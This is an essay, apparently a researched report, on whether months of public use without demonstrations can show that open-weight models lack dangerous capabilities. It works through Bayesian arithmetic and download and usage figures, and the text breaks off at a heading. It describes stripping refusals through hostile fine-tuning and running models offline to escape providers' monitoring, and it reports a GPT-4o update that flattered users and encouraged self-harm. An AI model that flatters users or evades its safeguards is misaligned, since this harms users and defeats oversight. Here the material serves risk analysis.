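# Does mass public use of open-weight models bound their undiscovered dangerous capabilities?

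## The claim and the terms it needs

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to a user. Some developers, such as Anthropic with Claude, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface (API). Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In 2026 the strongest of these come mainly from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (known outside China as Z.ai).

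When a model's weights are released, a great many people can use it, and some will try to get dangerous things out of it. People debating such releases therefore sometimes argue that if a model has been public for months and nobody has shown that it can, say, build a working cyberattack, it probably cannot. If this inference is sound, mass use limits how much danger can stay hidden, and the public does for free what a testing laboratory does at some expense. Whether it is sound depends on the exact evidence and conclusion, and people who use the argument tend to switch between several versions of it.

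### Open weights and hosted models

Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights. He classes the best-known families, including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, as open weights only. Someone who has the weights can run and retrain the model, but has to experiment to find out what it can do, because the weights themselves don't show this.

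*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the large practical differences between open-weight and hosted models. A company that hosts its model can filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because the copies were on other people's machines.

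Anyone with a copy can switch off the filters and train away the refusals that the developer built into the weights. Casper reports in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the same research, that the best training-based defences withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. According to the talk, a search of Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, turns up about 7,000 models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards.

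This freedom makes it both easier and harder to learn from public use. Without filters and account bans, people can probe an open model much harder than a hosted one. But nobody keeps a central log, so nobody knows how many people tried a given thing, how hard they tried or how often it worked. The security researcher Joshua Saxe explains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a hosted model's provider records attackers' usage, so defenders who later discover them can learn their methods, goals and targets from the logs. Attackers avoid that risk with open weights. The people with the strongest motive to find a dangerous capability therefore have little reason to announce it, and if they run the model on their own hardware, no one else has a record of their use.

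### Harm, demonstration and capability

A dangerous capability is an ability that would materially help someone cause severe harm, such as building weapons or writing working software exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system). A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, and users can remove an open model's refusals, so an assessor should disregard refusals.

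"Materially" leaves more room for argument, because how much a model helps depends on what a person could get elsewhere. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and it went ahead after concluding that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than those already available. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this standard changes with the models available. A model with a dangerous capability can pass if other models have the capability too, so passing doesn't show that the model lacks it.

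Someone who says that nothing has happened since a model's release may mean that nobody has seen harm, that nobody has demonstrated a dangerous capability, or that no such capability exists.

A model can plainly have a dangerous capability without harm following. Attackers have had AI tools for social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) for a few years, yet Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, observes that they have not completely remade their operations around them and that "the sky has not fallen". He reasonably takes this as support for the idea that defenders may gain more from AI than attackers do, but it would be absurd to conclude from it that models cannot write a phishing email. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a more recent case. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*,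 found that it could build complete exploits on its own, while Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes and partly reconsiders his earlier verdict that little had changed since its release.

A public demonstration is a success that people recognise as one and make known to outside observers. This excludes a criminal quietly using an exploit, a company finding a capability in-house and keeping it to itself, and a hobbyist getting a correct recipe without being able to tell that it is correct. An undiscovered capability is an ability that the model has, or that people can get it to show with modest resources, and that nobody has publicly demonstrated.

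The argument from public use is properly about whether we can infer that a model lacks a capability when nobody has demonstrated it. Absence of harm is usually weaker evidence, because harm also requires a willing attacker and a vulnerable target, and someone must then trace it to a particular model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) goes further, stating that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". Taken literally, this is too strong. If the capability would have made harm more likely, the absence of harm is some evidence that the model lacks the capability, and the question is how strong that evidence is.

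### Four levels of elicitation

A claim that a model can do something is also incomplete without a description of the elicitation used. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated sampling or further training. An ability that doesn't appear with a little elicitation may be obvious with more.

The lowest level of probing is plain prompting, in which a person types a request, perhaps rewords it a few times, and reads the answer. It takes the least effort and is presumably the most common kind.

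A prober can get more out of a model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. A model that fails to write an exploit in one go may manage it if it can run its code, read the error message and try forty more times. Lambert treats weights, harness and computing power as separate ingredients in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which he wrote for his newsletter, Interconnects, when Anthropic announced a hosted model with unusual hacking skills. He reckons that serving a model of eight trillion parameters would take on the order of a hundred high-end processors and cost roughly $10,000 a day. These figures are guesses, as he says, but they bear on who can do the probing, because far more people can download a very large model than can run it at full strength.

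The next level is post-training, meaning training done after the base model is built, including fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 is an example of how much this can add. Zhipu produced it solely by fine-tuning its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and the model became so much better at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company delayed releasing the weights to run safety tests. GLM-5.2 had been public since June 2026, two months before its successor, so anyone who had downloaded it already had the starting point. Whether the later model's skills count as an undiscovered capability of the earlier one depends on what the fine-tuning cost. A weekend's work on rented machines would fall within "modest cost", but a company's full post-training programme probably would not. Removing refusals is technically further training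 too, but thousands of models with refusals already removed are available, so most probers can get one for almost nothing. An assessor should therefore assume at every level that refusals have been removed.

Finally, some methods have not been invented yet. Developers cannot recall published weights, so people in 2028 will be able to apply new harnesses and training recipes to a model published in 2026, and public use to date has not tested those methods. A lack of reported dangerous capabilities can therefore bound, at most, what present methods can elicit. The bound is stronger for plain prompting, which every user does, than for serious post-training, which few can afford. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows in ordinary use and what it shows under the best elicitation available. Where this gap is wide, a model may have considerable hidden ability even if ordinary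 users have reported nothing dangerous for a long time.

### The argument, premise by premise

With these distinctions, we can state the argument in a form worth answering. Let X be a specific dangerous capability at a stated level of elicitation.

1. After release, many people run, modify and probe the model, and neither the developer nor the built-in safeguards can stop them.
2. Enough of them make qualified attempts at X. A qualified attempt is a try at a dangerous task by someone with the skill, tools and budget to succeed if the model is capable.
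3. If the model had X, at least one of these attempts would very probably succeed.
4. At least one success would very probably become a public demonstration, because researchers and companies gain credit by publishing, and because misuse leaves victims and traces.
5. Months have passed, people have kept watch, and no public demonstration of X has appeared.
6. Therefore the model probably lacks X at that level, or has it only in a form that takes more effort than anyone has yet spent.

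This version of the claim leaves room for uncertainty, and it does not depend on users' good will, because malicious users also test models. Some defenders of open release argue on these grounds that criminals try each new model as it appears, so society gets early warnings while the damage is still small. They add that untested capabilities therefore can't build up unnoticed to a large extent, as they might inside a company that keeps its models private.

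Premise 1 is hardly in dispute, and premise 5 can mostly be settled by looking carefully. The disagreement is about premises 2 to 4, and the answer depends on the capability. Plenty of people know how to test whether a model can break a web browser, and they can check an exploit by running it. Few people can judge a protocol for growing a virus. Fewer still have a laboratory, and those who do have good reasons not to try the protocol or publish the results. Months without reports of dangerous capabilities might therefore be fair evidence about a model's hacking ability but almost worthless as evidence about its ability in biology. When attempts share a cause of failure, such as an inadequate harness that everyone relies on, a million failures also provide little more evidence than one.

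### The alarms of 2019 and 2023

Much of the argument's appeal is historical. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* described GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and announced that the company would withhold the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI released a much smaller version, then larger ones in stages. By August it had released a version with 774 million parameters and planned to release the full model, with 1,558 million, within a few months, though it said that malicious use of the smaller one could change the plan. It released the full model in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitting that it could not be aware of all threats. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process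 but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

This was an early and fairly careful use of public silence as evidence. OpenAI watched a smaller model and drew a conclusion about a larger one, which adds a step that the five premises do not contain. It was also watching for misuse, which it suggested might be rare for a reason unrelated to public testing: people would be more likely to misuse text generators once the output became more reliable and coherent.

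The second alarm came with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI kept that model's weights private, but Meta had begun to publish its LLaMA models the same year, and people feared what open models might soon make possible, especially in biology. Lambert writes in Interconnects that both waves of alarm "came and went". He says many people expected disinformation to become the red line for open text models somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but it turned out to have "different bottlenecks". Defenders of open release conclude that those who predict disaster from open weights have a poor record and that a lack of model ability seldom holds attackers back.

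Both conclusions are fair but limited, because two false alarms are few to judge by and the models have changed a great deal since. The alarm about GPT-2 could have been wrong simply because GPT-2 was weak. Some fears also proved justified. Lambert counts non-consensual deepfakes, made with open image models, as a red line already crossed, and Casper reports that producers of child abuse imagery favour open models because they run offline, where hardly anyone can moderate them. Lambert also accepts that hacking might become the point at which releasing a text model turns "morally grey".

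### Who holds which position

The dispute resumed in July 2026, after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost and the US government weighed action against Chinese models. More than a hundred companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. The signatories acknowledge that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that openness lets a broad community examine models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, make the same point with a saying from open-source software, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Both sources support premise 1 and supply part of the case for premises 2 to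 4, but neither claims that a capability does not exist if nobody has demonstrated it.

Another defender, the programmer who blogs as antirez, calls open weights the mildest of AI's dangers, partly because he expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier laboratory testing a new closed model. Lambert says strong open models make it easier for outsiders, who would otherwise depend on one company's word, to judge how dangerous a given level of ability is.

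Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). It sells hosted models, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied this and said that the company had never advocated one. Anthropic does worry that open models may carry a higher risk of cyber and biological misuse, because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. Amodei also doubts that broad access must favour defenders, since a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while the defence would take years. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. On that view, even if mass public use does bound a model's undiscovered dangerous capabilities, it does so only after the weights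 have been released.

Biology also shows why a lack of visible harm can be misleading. Suppose that a release adds a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a pandemic like COVID-19, and that such a pandemic kills 30 million people. The expected toll is 30,000 deaths a year, yet an observer would see nothing in 999 years out of 1,000. Someone can accept this reasoning without opposing open release, because they may think that open weights help safety research and public awareness enough to outweigh even a toll of that size.

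Scott Alexander declares himself neutral in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, but proposes waiting for the "first foreshock" before anyone spends political effort on restrictions. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and that one AI-assisted attack that killed two people would be enough to make governments act. He raises the best objection himself, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no attempts between those two points. In that case premise 2 fails, and the lack of incidents reflects a lack of attempts. Alexander thinks it more likely that AI would also raise the number of attempts, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. His position requires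 hidden capabilities to surface first in small incidents, but it doesn't require them to be rare.

The absence of reported dangers is not the only evidence about what an open model can do, because tests of older closed models of similar strength also give some idea. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute found two recent open models performed on cyber tasks much like closed models released four to seven months before them. If tests of those closed models found a dangerous capability, a few months without reports of it after the open release should not reassure anyone.

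### What an assessor has to do

Anyone applying the argument to an actual model should first specify the capability, the level of elicitation, and whether the question is about harm, demonstration or ability.

1. Decide how far silence should move belief. Besides a starting probability this takes two quantities. The first, λ, is the number of public demonstrations to expect if the capability exists and present methods can reach it. The second, u, is the chance that, although the capability exists, no prober can demonstrate it publicly, for a reason common to all of them.
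2. Find out how much of the public use was a test at all. That means counting qualified attempts, and comparing the dangerous task with the model's operational profile, the mix of inputs and tasks it meets in actual use.
3. Calculate what bound those attempts place on the model's rate of success.
4. Estimate how many capabilities remain unseen, for which statisticians use the missing mass, the probability that the next observation belongs to a kind not yet seen.
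5. Check the faith in many eyes against open-source software, which has decades of records on how long serious flaws lasted in code that anyone could read.
6. Compare what the public found in released models with what testers found when they set out to elicit a particular capability.
7. Put the pieces together for a real model. GLM-5.3 suits the purpose, since its weights are public and professional testers have examined it for a specific danger.
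8. State the conclusion for a named capability, level of elicitation and date, at whatever strength the evidence allows.

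## How much silence should change belief

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much silence should change belief. Here the hypothesis is that a model has a particular dangerous capability, and the evidence is that nobody has publicly demonstrated it since the release. The rule is easiest to apply to odds, where a probability of 20% becomes 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. To revise the odds, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

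### The formula and its floor

If the model lacks the capability, silence is almost certain. Somebody might publish a fake or mistaken report that survives checking, but even a 1% chance of that would change the likelihood ratio by only about 1%, so we can set the probability of silence in this case to 1.

If the model has the capability, silence can come about in two ways. With probability u, a failure shared by all the probers rules out any public demonstration, and silence is certain. Otherwise, with probability 1 − u, the probers have separate chances, and all of them may happen to fail or keep quiet. Suppose that n qualified people try and that each has a small, independent chance p of producing a public demonstration. The chance that none does is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np), and np is the expected number of demonstrations, λ. Adding the two cases gives

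P(silence | capability) = u + (1 − u)e^(−λ)

and therefore

posterior odds = prior odds × [u + (1 − u)e^(−λ)].

More users mean a larger λ. As λ grows, the second term approaches zero, but the first term doesn't change. So however many people use the model, silence can never reduce the odds below u times their original value. If u is 0.3, at least 30% of the original odds remain.

The same formula applies when cryptographers test whether a large number is prime. A number that is not prime passes one round of the usual test with a probability of at most 1/4, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk of accepting one to 2^−128, a common security target. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, point out that a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in the computer's memory and make the program accept every number. If this has probability p_f, the risk after k rounds is 4^(−k)(1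 − p_f) + p_f, where p_f takes the place of u. They estimate p_f at 2.6 × 10^−13 for a program that has been in ordinary memory for a month. This is more than 2^80 times the target, and more rounds of testing do not reduce it.

### From ten million users to 0.6 demonstrations

To estimate λ, an assessor multiplies the number of users by the share of people, or the chance of success, at each step between using the model and publishing a demonstration. The values below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic; how much real use counts as a test is a separate question.

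| Factor | Illustrative value | Left after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 people |
| Share who try the dangerous task | 0.0001 | 1,000 people |
| Share of those who are qualified | 0.02 | 20 people |
| Chance that a qualified person succeeds, if the model is capable | 0.3 | 6 successes |
| Chance that someone recognises the success | 0.5 | 3 recognised successes |
| Chance that a recognised success becomes public | 0.2 | 0.6 demonstrations |

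So λ is 0.6. Even with no shared failure, silence would then have a probability of e^(−0.6), or about 55%, if the model were capable. (The exact figure for 20 people with a 3% chance each is 54.4%, so the approximation costs little.)

Now suppose that the assessor began with a 20% probability that the model has the capability, and that u is 0.3. The multiplier is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.549, or 0.684. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.171, and the probability from 20% to about 14.6%. Ten million users and months of silence have bought a reduction of about five percentage points. Other values of λ and u give these results, again from a prior of 20%:

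| | u = 0.01 | u = 0.1 | u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6 | 12.2% | 12.9% | 14.6% |
| λ = 5 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 7.1% |
| λ = 500 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 7.0% |

In the top row, u makes little difference because there has been too little effective probing for silence to be strong evidence. In the lower rows, the probability depends almost entirely on u. With u at 0.3, raising λ from 5 to 500, which would take a hundred times as many users, lowers the probability only from 7.1% to 7.0%. Reducing u to 0.01 while leaving λ at 5 lowers it from 7.1% to 0.4%. Adding users soon stops helping, since the multiplier is within 10% of its floor after about three expected demonstrations when u is 0.3, and after about seven when u is 0.01.

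Belief after silence also depends on the prior, because silence only multiplies the prior odds. At u = 0.3 and a very large λ, a prior of 50% falls to 23%, and a prior of 2% falls to 0.6%. If tests of similar closed models found the capability, an assessor should start with a high prior.

### When nobody knows λ

The calculation so far treats λ as a known number. An assessor might know the number of downloads fairly well but have only a vague idea of how many users try to build an exploit, or of how many would publish one. Multiplying best guesses for these quantities can give a badly wrong result.

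*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines this mistake in an older argument from silence. Astronomers estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, a product of seven factors. Many of the estimates are large, yet nobody has detected a civilisation, and people have looked for special explanations. The paper gives a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at any one star, and we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or 100 expected civilisations among 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10^−44. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty 21.45% of the time.

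The published estimates show a similar pattern. About 64% put the expected number of civilisations above 100, but when Sandberg and colleagues randomly combined published values for the separate factors, 30% of the products were below one.

Low values of λ contribute most to the average of e^(−λ), because e^(−λ) is close to 1 when λ is small and close to 0 when λ is large. Suppose an assessor thinks λ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 9.9. The mean is 5, and with u at 0.01 the table would give a fall from 20% to 0.4% in the probability that the model is capable. Averaging over the two values instead gives a probability of silence of about 46% if the model is capable, and the 20% falls only to 10.3%. The assessor should therefore use a range for each factor and average the probability of silence over those ranges, rather than calculate it from best guesses.

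More users would help with uncertainty about λ, but not with a shared failure (u). A hundred times as many users of the same kind would raise the lower value of λ from 0.1 to 10, and continued silence would then be strong evidence.

### Two silent beacons

The search for Air France Flight 447, which disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard, shows how professionals have handled u. Each of its two flight recorders carried a beacon that should have given off a sound underwater. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. In 2010, after further failed searches, the French accident investigators asked a team of analysts to calculate where the wreck was likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) explains how the team decided how much weight to give the silence.

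The analysts gave the sensors a 90% chance of picking up a working beacon within range, and each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. But the beacons might have been mounted so close together that a crash would destroy both or neither, in which case the chance was only 72%, the same as with one beacon. The 28% chance of hearing neither follows the formula above, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, where 0.2 is the chance that both beacons were destroyed. The analysts leaned towards dependence and used a detection probability of 77%, so they multiplied the weight of each location the ships had covered by 0.23. If they had assumed full independence, they would have multiplied it by about 0.08.

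Stone and colleagues were even more sceptical about the search in the first days after the crash, when aircraft and ships looked for floating debris for almost six days and found none. In theory, the search should have succeeded. They therefore allowed a 70% chance (u = 0.7 in the terms used here) that it had been ineffective "for reasons unknown to us", and set the probability of failure at 0.7 + 0.3q, where q is the calculated chance that a working search would miss the debris.

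Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, a week into a search guided by the new analysis. It lay in an area that the ships had thoroughly covered two years earlier. Investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery and got no signal, which suggests that both beacons had failed in the crash. Welsh (2014) observes in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area because of the earlier search.

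The analysts had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed both were dead, and the wreck lay in one of its likely areas. In Stone (2014), *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, the lead analyst concludes that a single calculation covering both the beacons and the location would have been better. The silence would then have made it less likely that the wreck was in the searched area and more likely that the beacons were dead.

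Likewise, if a model has the capability but nobody has demonstrated it, the probability of a shared failure rises from u to u / [u + (1 − u)e^(−λ)]. With u at 0.3 and λ at 5, it rises from 30% to 98%. An assessor checking whether the conclusion is wrong should therefore spend little time counting more users and instead look for something that could have stopped all of them from demonstrating the capability.

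### Where a shared failure comes from

The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a zoologist who studies ocean life by casting a net and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. If anything smaller escapes through the holes, he would have made the same catch whether or not the sea held small creatures, and casting the net more times would not help him find out. The philosopher Elliott Sober treats this as a selection effect, meaning that the method of observation limits what an observer can see.

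Many people can probe a model without any of them reporting a dangerous capability it has. They may all use harnesses that stop after twenty steps when the task needs fifty. They may all lack some data needed for fine-tuning. Or everyone able to recognise a success may have a good reason not to publish it. More downloads by people with the same tools and motives don't make any of these obstacles less likely.

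*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of a cabin surrounded by snow. If there are no bear tracks in the snow, that is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend who always covers up bear tracks is staying there, clean snow is equally likely with or without a bear, so it isn't evidence either way. In this case, u = 1. If there is only a 30% chance that the friend has covered any tracks, u = 0.3, and clean snow is still some evidence that no bear has visited. Stephens also requires that someone looks for tracks. A person who stays indoors and sees no tracks learns nothing about bears, just as an assessor learns nothing about a model's hacking ability from users who only ask it for recipes.

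The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", often used against arguments from silence, is false if taken literally. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, sets out Sober's simple proof. If finding something would make a hypothesis more probable, then looking and not finding it must make the hypothesis less probable, at least slightly. Sober therefore reads the slogan as saying that absence of evidence is often very weak evidence. The formula gives the same result when λ is small. The multiplier is then roughly 1 − (1 − u)λ, so with λ at 0.01 and u at 0.3, silence reduces the odds by only 0.7%. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, likewise regard the textbook examples of that supposed fallacy as weak arguments of a legitimate kind.

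On Strevens's reading, silence is usually evidence but not objective evidence. He imagines an expedition digging for fossils of an intermediate species. If it finds one, everybody can agree that the species existed, whatever they thought the chances of a find were. If it finds nothing, how much this counts against the species' existence depends on how likely the species was to leave fossils and how likely the expedition was to dig in the right place, and scientists can reasonably disagree about both. Public use of a model has the same asymmetry. One verified exploit should convince people that the capability exists, whether they expected 500 demonstrations or none. Months of silence should greatly change the belief of someone who expected 500 but barely change that of someone who expected none.

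Strevens himself allows that excluding such evidence from science altogether may go too far, and an assessor who has to reach a decision must take it into account. But people who disagree about λ and u disagree about how strong the evidence is, and reporting only the final probability hides that disagreement. The assessor should also publish λ and u, with the grounds for each.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

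The assessor's own reasoning can fail as well. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss expert reports that give a catastrophe a minute probability. Such a report gives the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the probability we want is

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

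Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

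A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a flaw in the safety case for an American particle collider, which physicists had examined closely. Part of the case was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. But no one would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction, so we would see a long record of survival even if such collisions were dangerous, which means the Earth's survival taken alone had a u of 1. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed this flaw and repaired the argument using estimates of when planets form.

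The equivalent flaw in an argument from public use is a mistake about how a model was probed, such as believing that skilled people have tested it when they have only used it for ordinary programming. Not every such mistake would hide a capability. Still, an informal account of what millions of strangers have done with a model is surely less reliable than a published paper, and I see little basis for setting u below 1% without specific evidence about who tried what.

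Mistakes can run in either direction. The assessor may have underestimated the number of probers, in which case silence is stronger evidence than it seemed. Allowing for error can therefore lower a moderate probability estimate as well as raise it. But when the argument has already driven the probability close to zero, it has much more room to rise than to fall, so allowing for error will nearly always raise it. Some chance of error always remains, which may seem to mean that no argument can ever reassure anyone. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments fail together, and that a small remaining risk can be acceptable if the stakes are small enough.

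### Silence from millions

Silence from millions of users is some evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Whenever λ is above zero and u is below 1, silence lowers the probability of such a capability, and in the illustrative case it reduced the odds by almost a third. A defender of open release could also argue that a large crowd is varied, and that among ten million people somebody will have an unusual harness or an unusual reason to publish. Variety can reduce u, but only through users who differ from the rest. Another million users with the same interface and the same interests would leave u unchanged.

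Silence should change belief substantially when λ is at least about five even under pessimistic assumptions and u is no more than a few per cent. Those conditions are most plausible for a task that many qualified people want to try, using different methods, where success is easy to verify and publishing it brings some reward. Finding a certain kind of flaw in popular web software might qualify, since many companies pay for reports.

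Reports of failure also help. A long public record of competent failures is much better evidence that a capability is absent than an empty record is. Gunn and colleagues illustrate this with a police line-up in which only about half the witnesses pick out a guilty suspect. If all ten witnesses choose the same man, something about the line-up probably pointed them to him. If 1% of line-ups are biased in this way and half of suspects are guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%, and beyond three witnesses it begins to fall. People who are seriously probing a model should likewise produce a messy record, with half-working exploits, abandoned attempts and the occasional false alarm. If there are none of these, the most likely explanation may be that hardly anybody is trying, and the assessor should lower λ.

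Where u remains high, a different kind of evidence can lower the probability more than additional users would. If u is 0.3 and λ is already very large, a prior of 20% falls to 7.0%, and ten times as many users would leave it there. If testers then look for the capability directly and find nothing, the probability falls to about 0.7%, assuming they had only a 10% chance of missing it if it existed, for reasons unrelated to those that stopped the public from finding it.

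## How much public use counts as a test

The calculation of λ in the previous section assumed ten million users, a thousand of whom tried the dangerous task. Those numbers were invented, and nobody publishes the real ones. The public can see how often people download a model, how many modified versions they upload, and how much text some hosting companies process with it. An assessor has to estimate the number of qualified attempts from these figures.

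### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 open language models from Hugging Face by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Any request to the server that stores a model's files counts as a download, so a company's software-testing system may add one every time a programmer changes a line of code, even if it fetches the same small model each time. Lambert and Brand warn that automated systems, bots and repeated fetches inflate the totals, particularly for small models. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, mentions spikes of ten million or more downloads for one small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

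Download totals also depend on who counts them. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026, including 154 million in February. At February's pace, the total would have reached about 1.8 billion by mid-August, when Fortune (2026) reported that it had passed 3 billion. Growth may have sped up, but the larger count probably also includes versions that Lambert and Brand leave out.

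Download counts miss some use almost entirely. A company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand machines counts as one download, and cloud services keep their own copies for customers. Download counts can also overstate use, because a downloaded copy may never run. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026), a study of applications on Hugging Face, says that downloads measure attention and do not show how people use a model, and that a much-downloaded model may appear in no public application.

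Most downloads are also of small models, but dangerous capabilities are most likely in the largest ones. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters make up about three quarters of Lambert and Brand's total, because they are cheap to run and convenient for automated testing. By 23 May 2026, a two-billion-parameter Qwen model had 207 million downloads, while GLM-5, in a compressed format, had 7.9 million. An ordinary home computer cannot run a model of GLM-5's size, so even 7.9 million overstates how many people have used their own copy.

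A derivative, a modified version of a model that somebody has uploaded, is better evidence of effort. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones a day during the first seven months of 2026. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads go to models that people have modified at least twice. But many derivatives are just compressed copies, and some are junk. Lambert and Brand excluded any with five downloads or fewer and still found that spam caused most of a jump in June 2024. Someone who fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions learns nothing about whether it can build an exploit, but does know how to train a model further. Derivatives therefore give some idea of how many people could attempt the more demanding kinds of elicitation.

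Researchers have the best reasons to publish what they find, but they concentrate on a few models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers and found Qwen in 22% of those that used a single model family. OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared in 0.7%, although its two models had a combined 106 million downloads by May 2026. Part of the gap arises because gpt-oss came out only in August 2025. Even so, researchers can pay little attention to a widely downloaded model.

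### From tokens to sessions

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, by sending requests to a company that hosts a copy. OpenRouter passes such requests to hundreds of open and closed models. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 209 billion requests and 3.13 quadrillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models handled 31% of the tokens in the first week of that period. In the week of 23 November they handled 78%, or about 195 trillion of the roughly 250 trillion tokens that went through OpenRouter.

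Agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, sent 79% of the tokens in November but made only 21% of the requests. An average agentic request contained 86,200 tokens in October, compared with about 3,500 for a human one, and 99% of agents' tokens were input. At each step, the software resends the earlier instructions, files and results to the model. Agents averaged 112 turns per conversation. If each turn is one request, a conversation uses about 9.7 million tokens, and 195 trillion tokens amount to about 20 million conversations. That is still a lot of use, but the token count makes it look much larger.

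The same data show that money is a small obstacle for anyone willing to use a hosted copy. Agentic users paid an average of $0.12 per million tokens in early November, so a conversation of that length costs a little over a dollar, and a hundred attempts at an exploit might cost $120. Hardware costs matter more to someone who wants to retrain a very large model or keep the work off other people's computers.

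OpenRouter records only the traffic that passes through it. Its customers also favour cheap models. In early December the three most used models were all labelled "Flash", a name companies give to faster, cheaper versions, and OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* put GLM 5.3 Flash third with 12.6 trillion tokens in a week. If users of a Flash model report no dangerous capabilities, that is only weak evidence that a stronger model with a similar name has none. Closed models still receive nearly three quarters of the money spent on the platform, which suggests that customers still use them for much of their hardest work.

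### What people ask for

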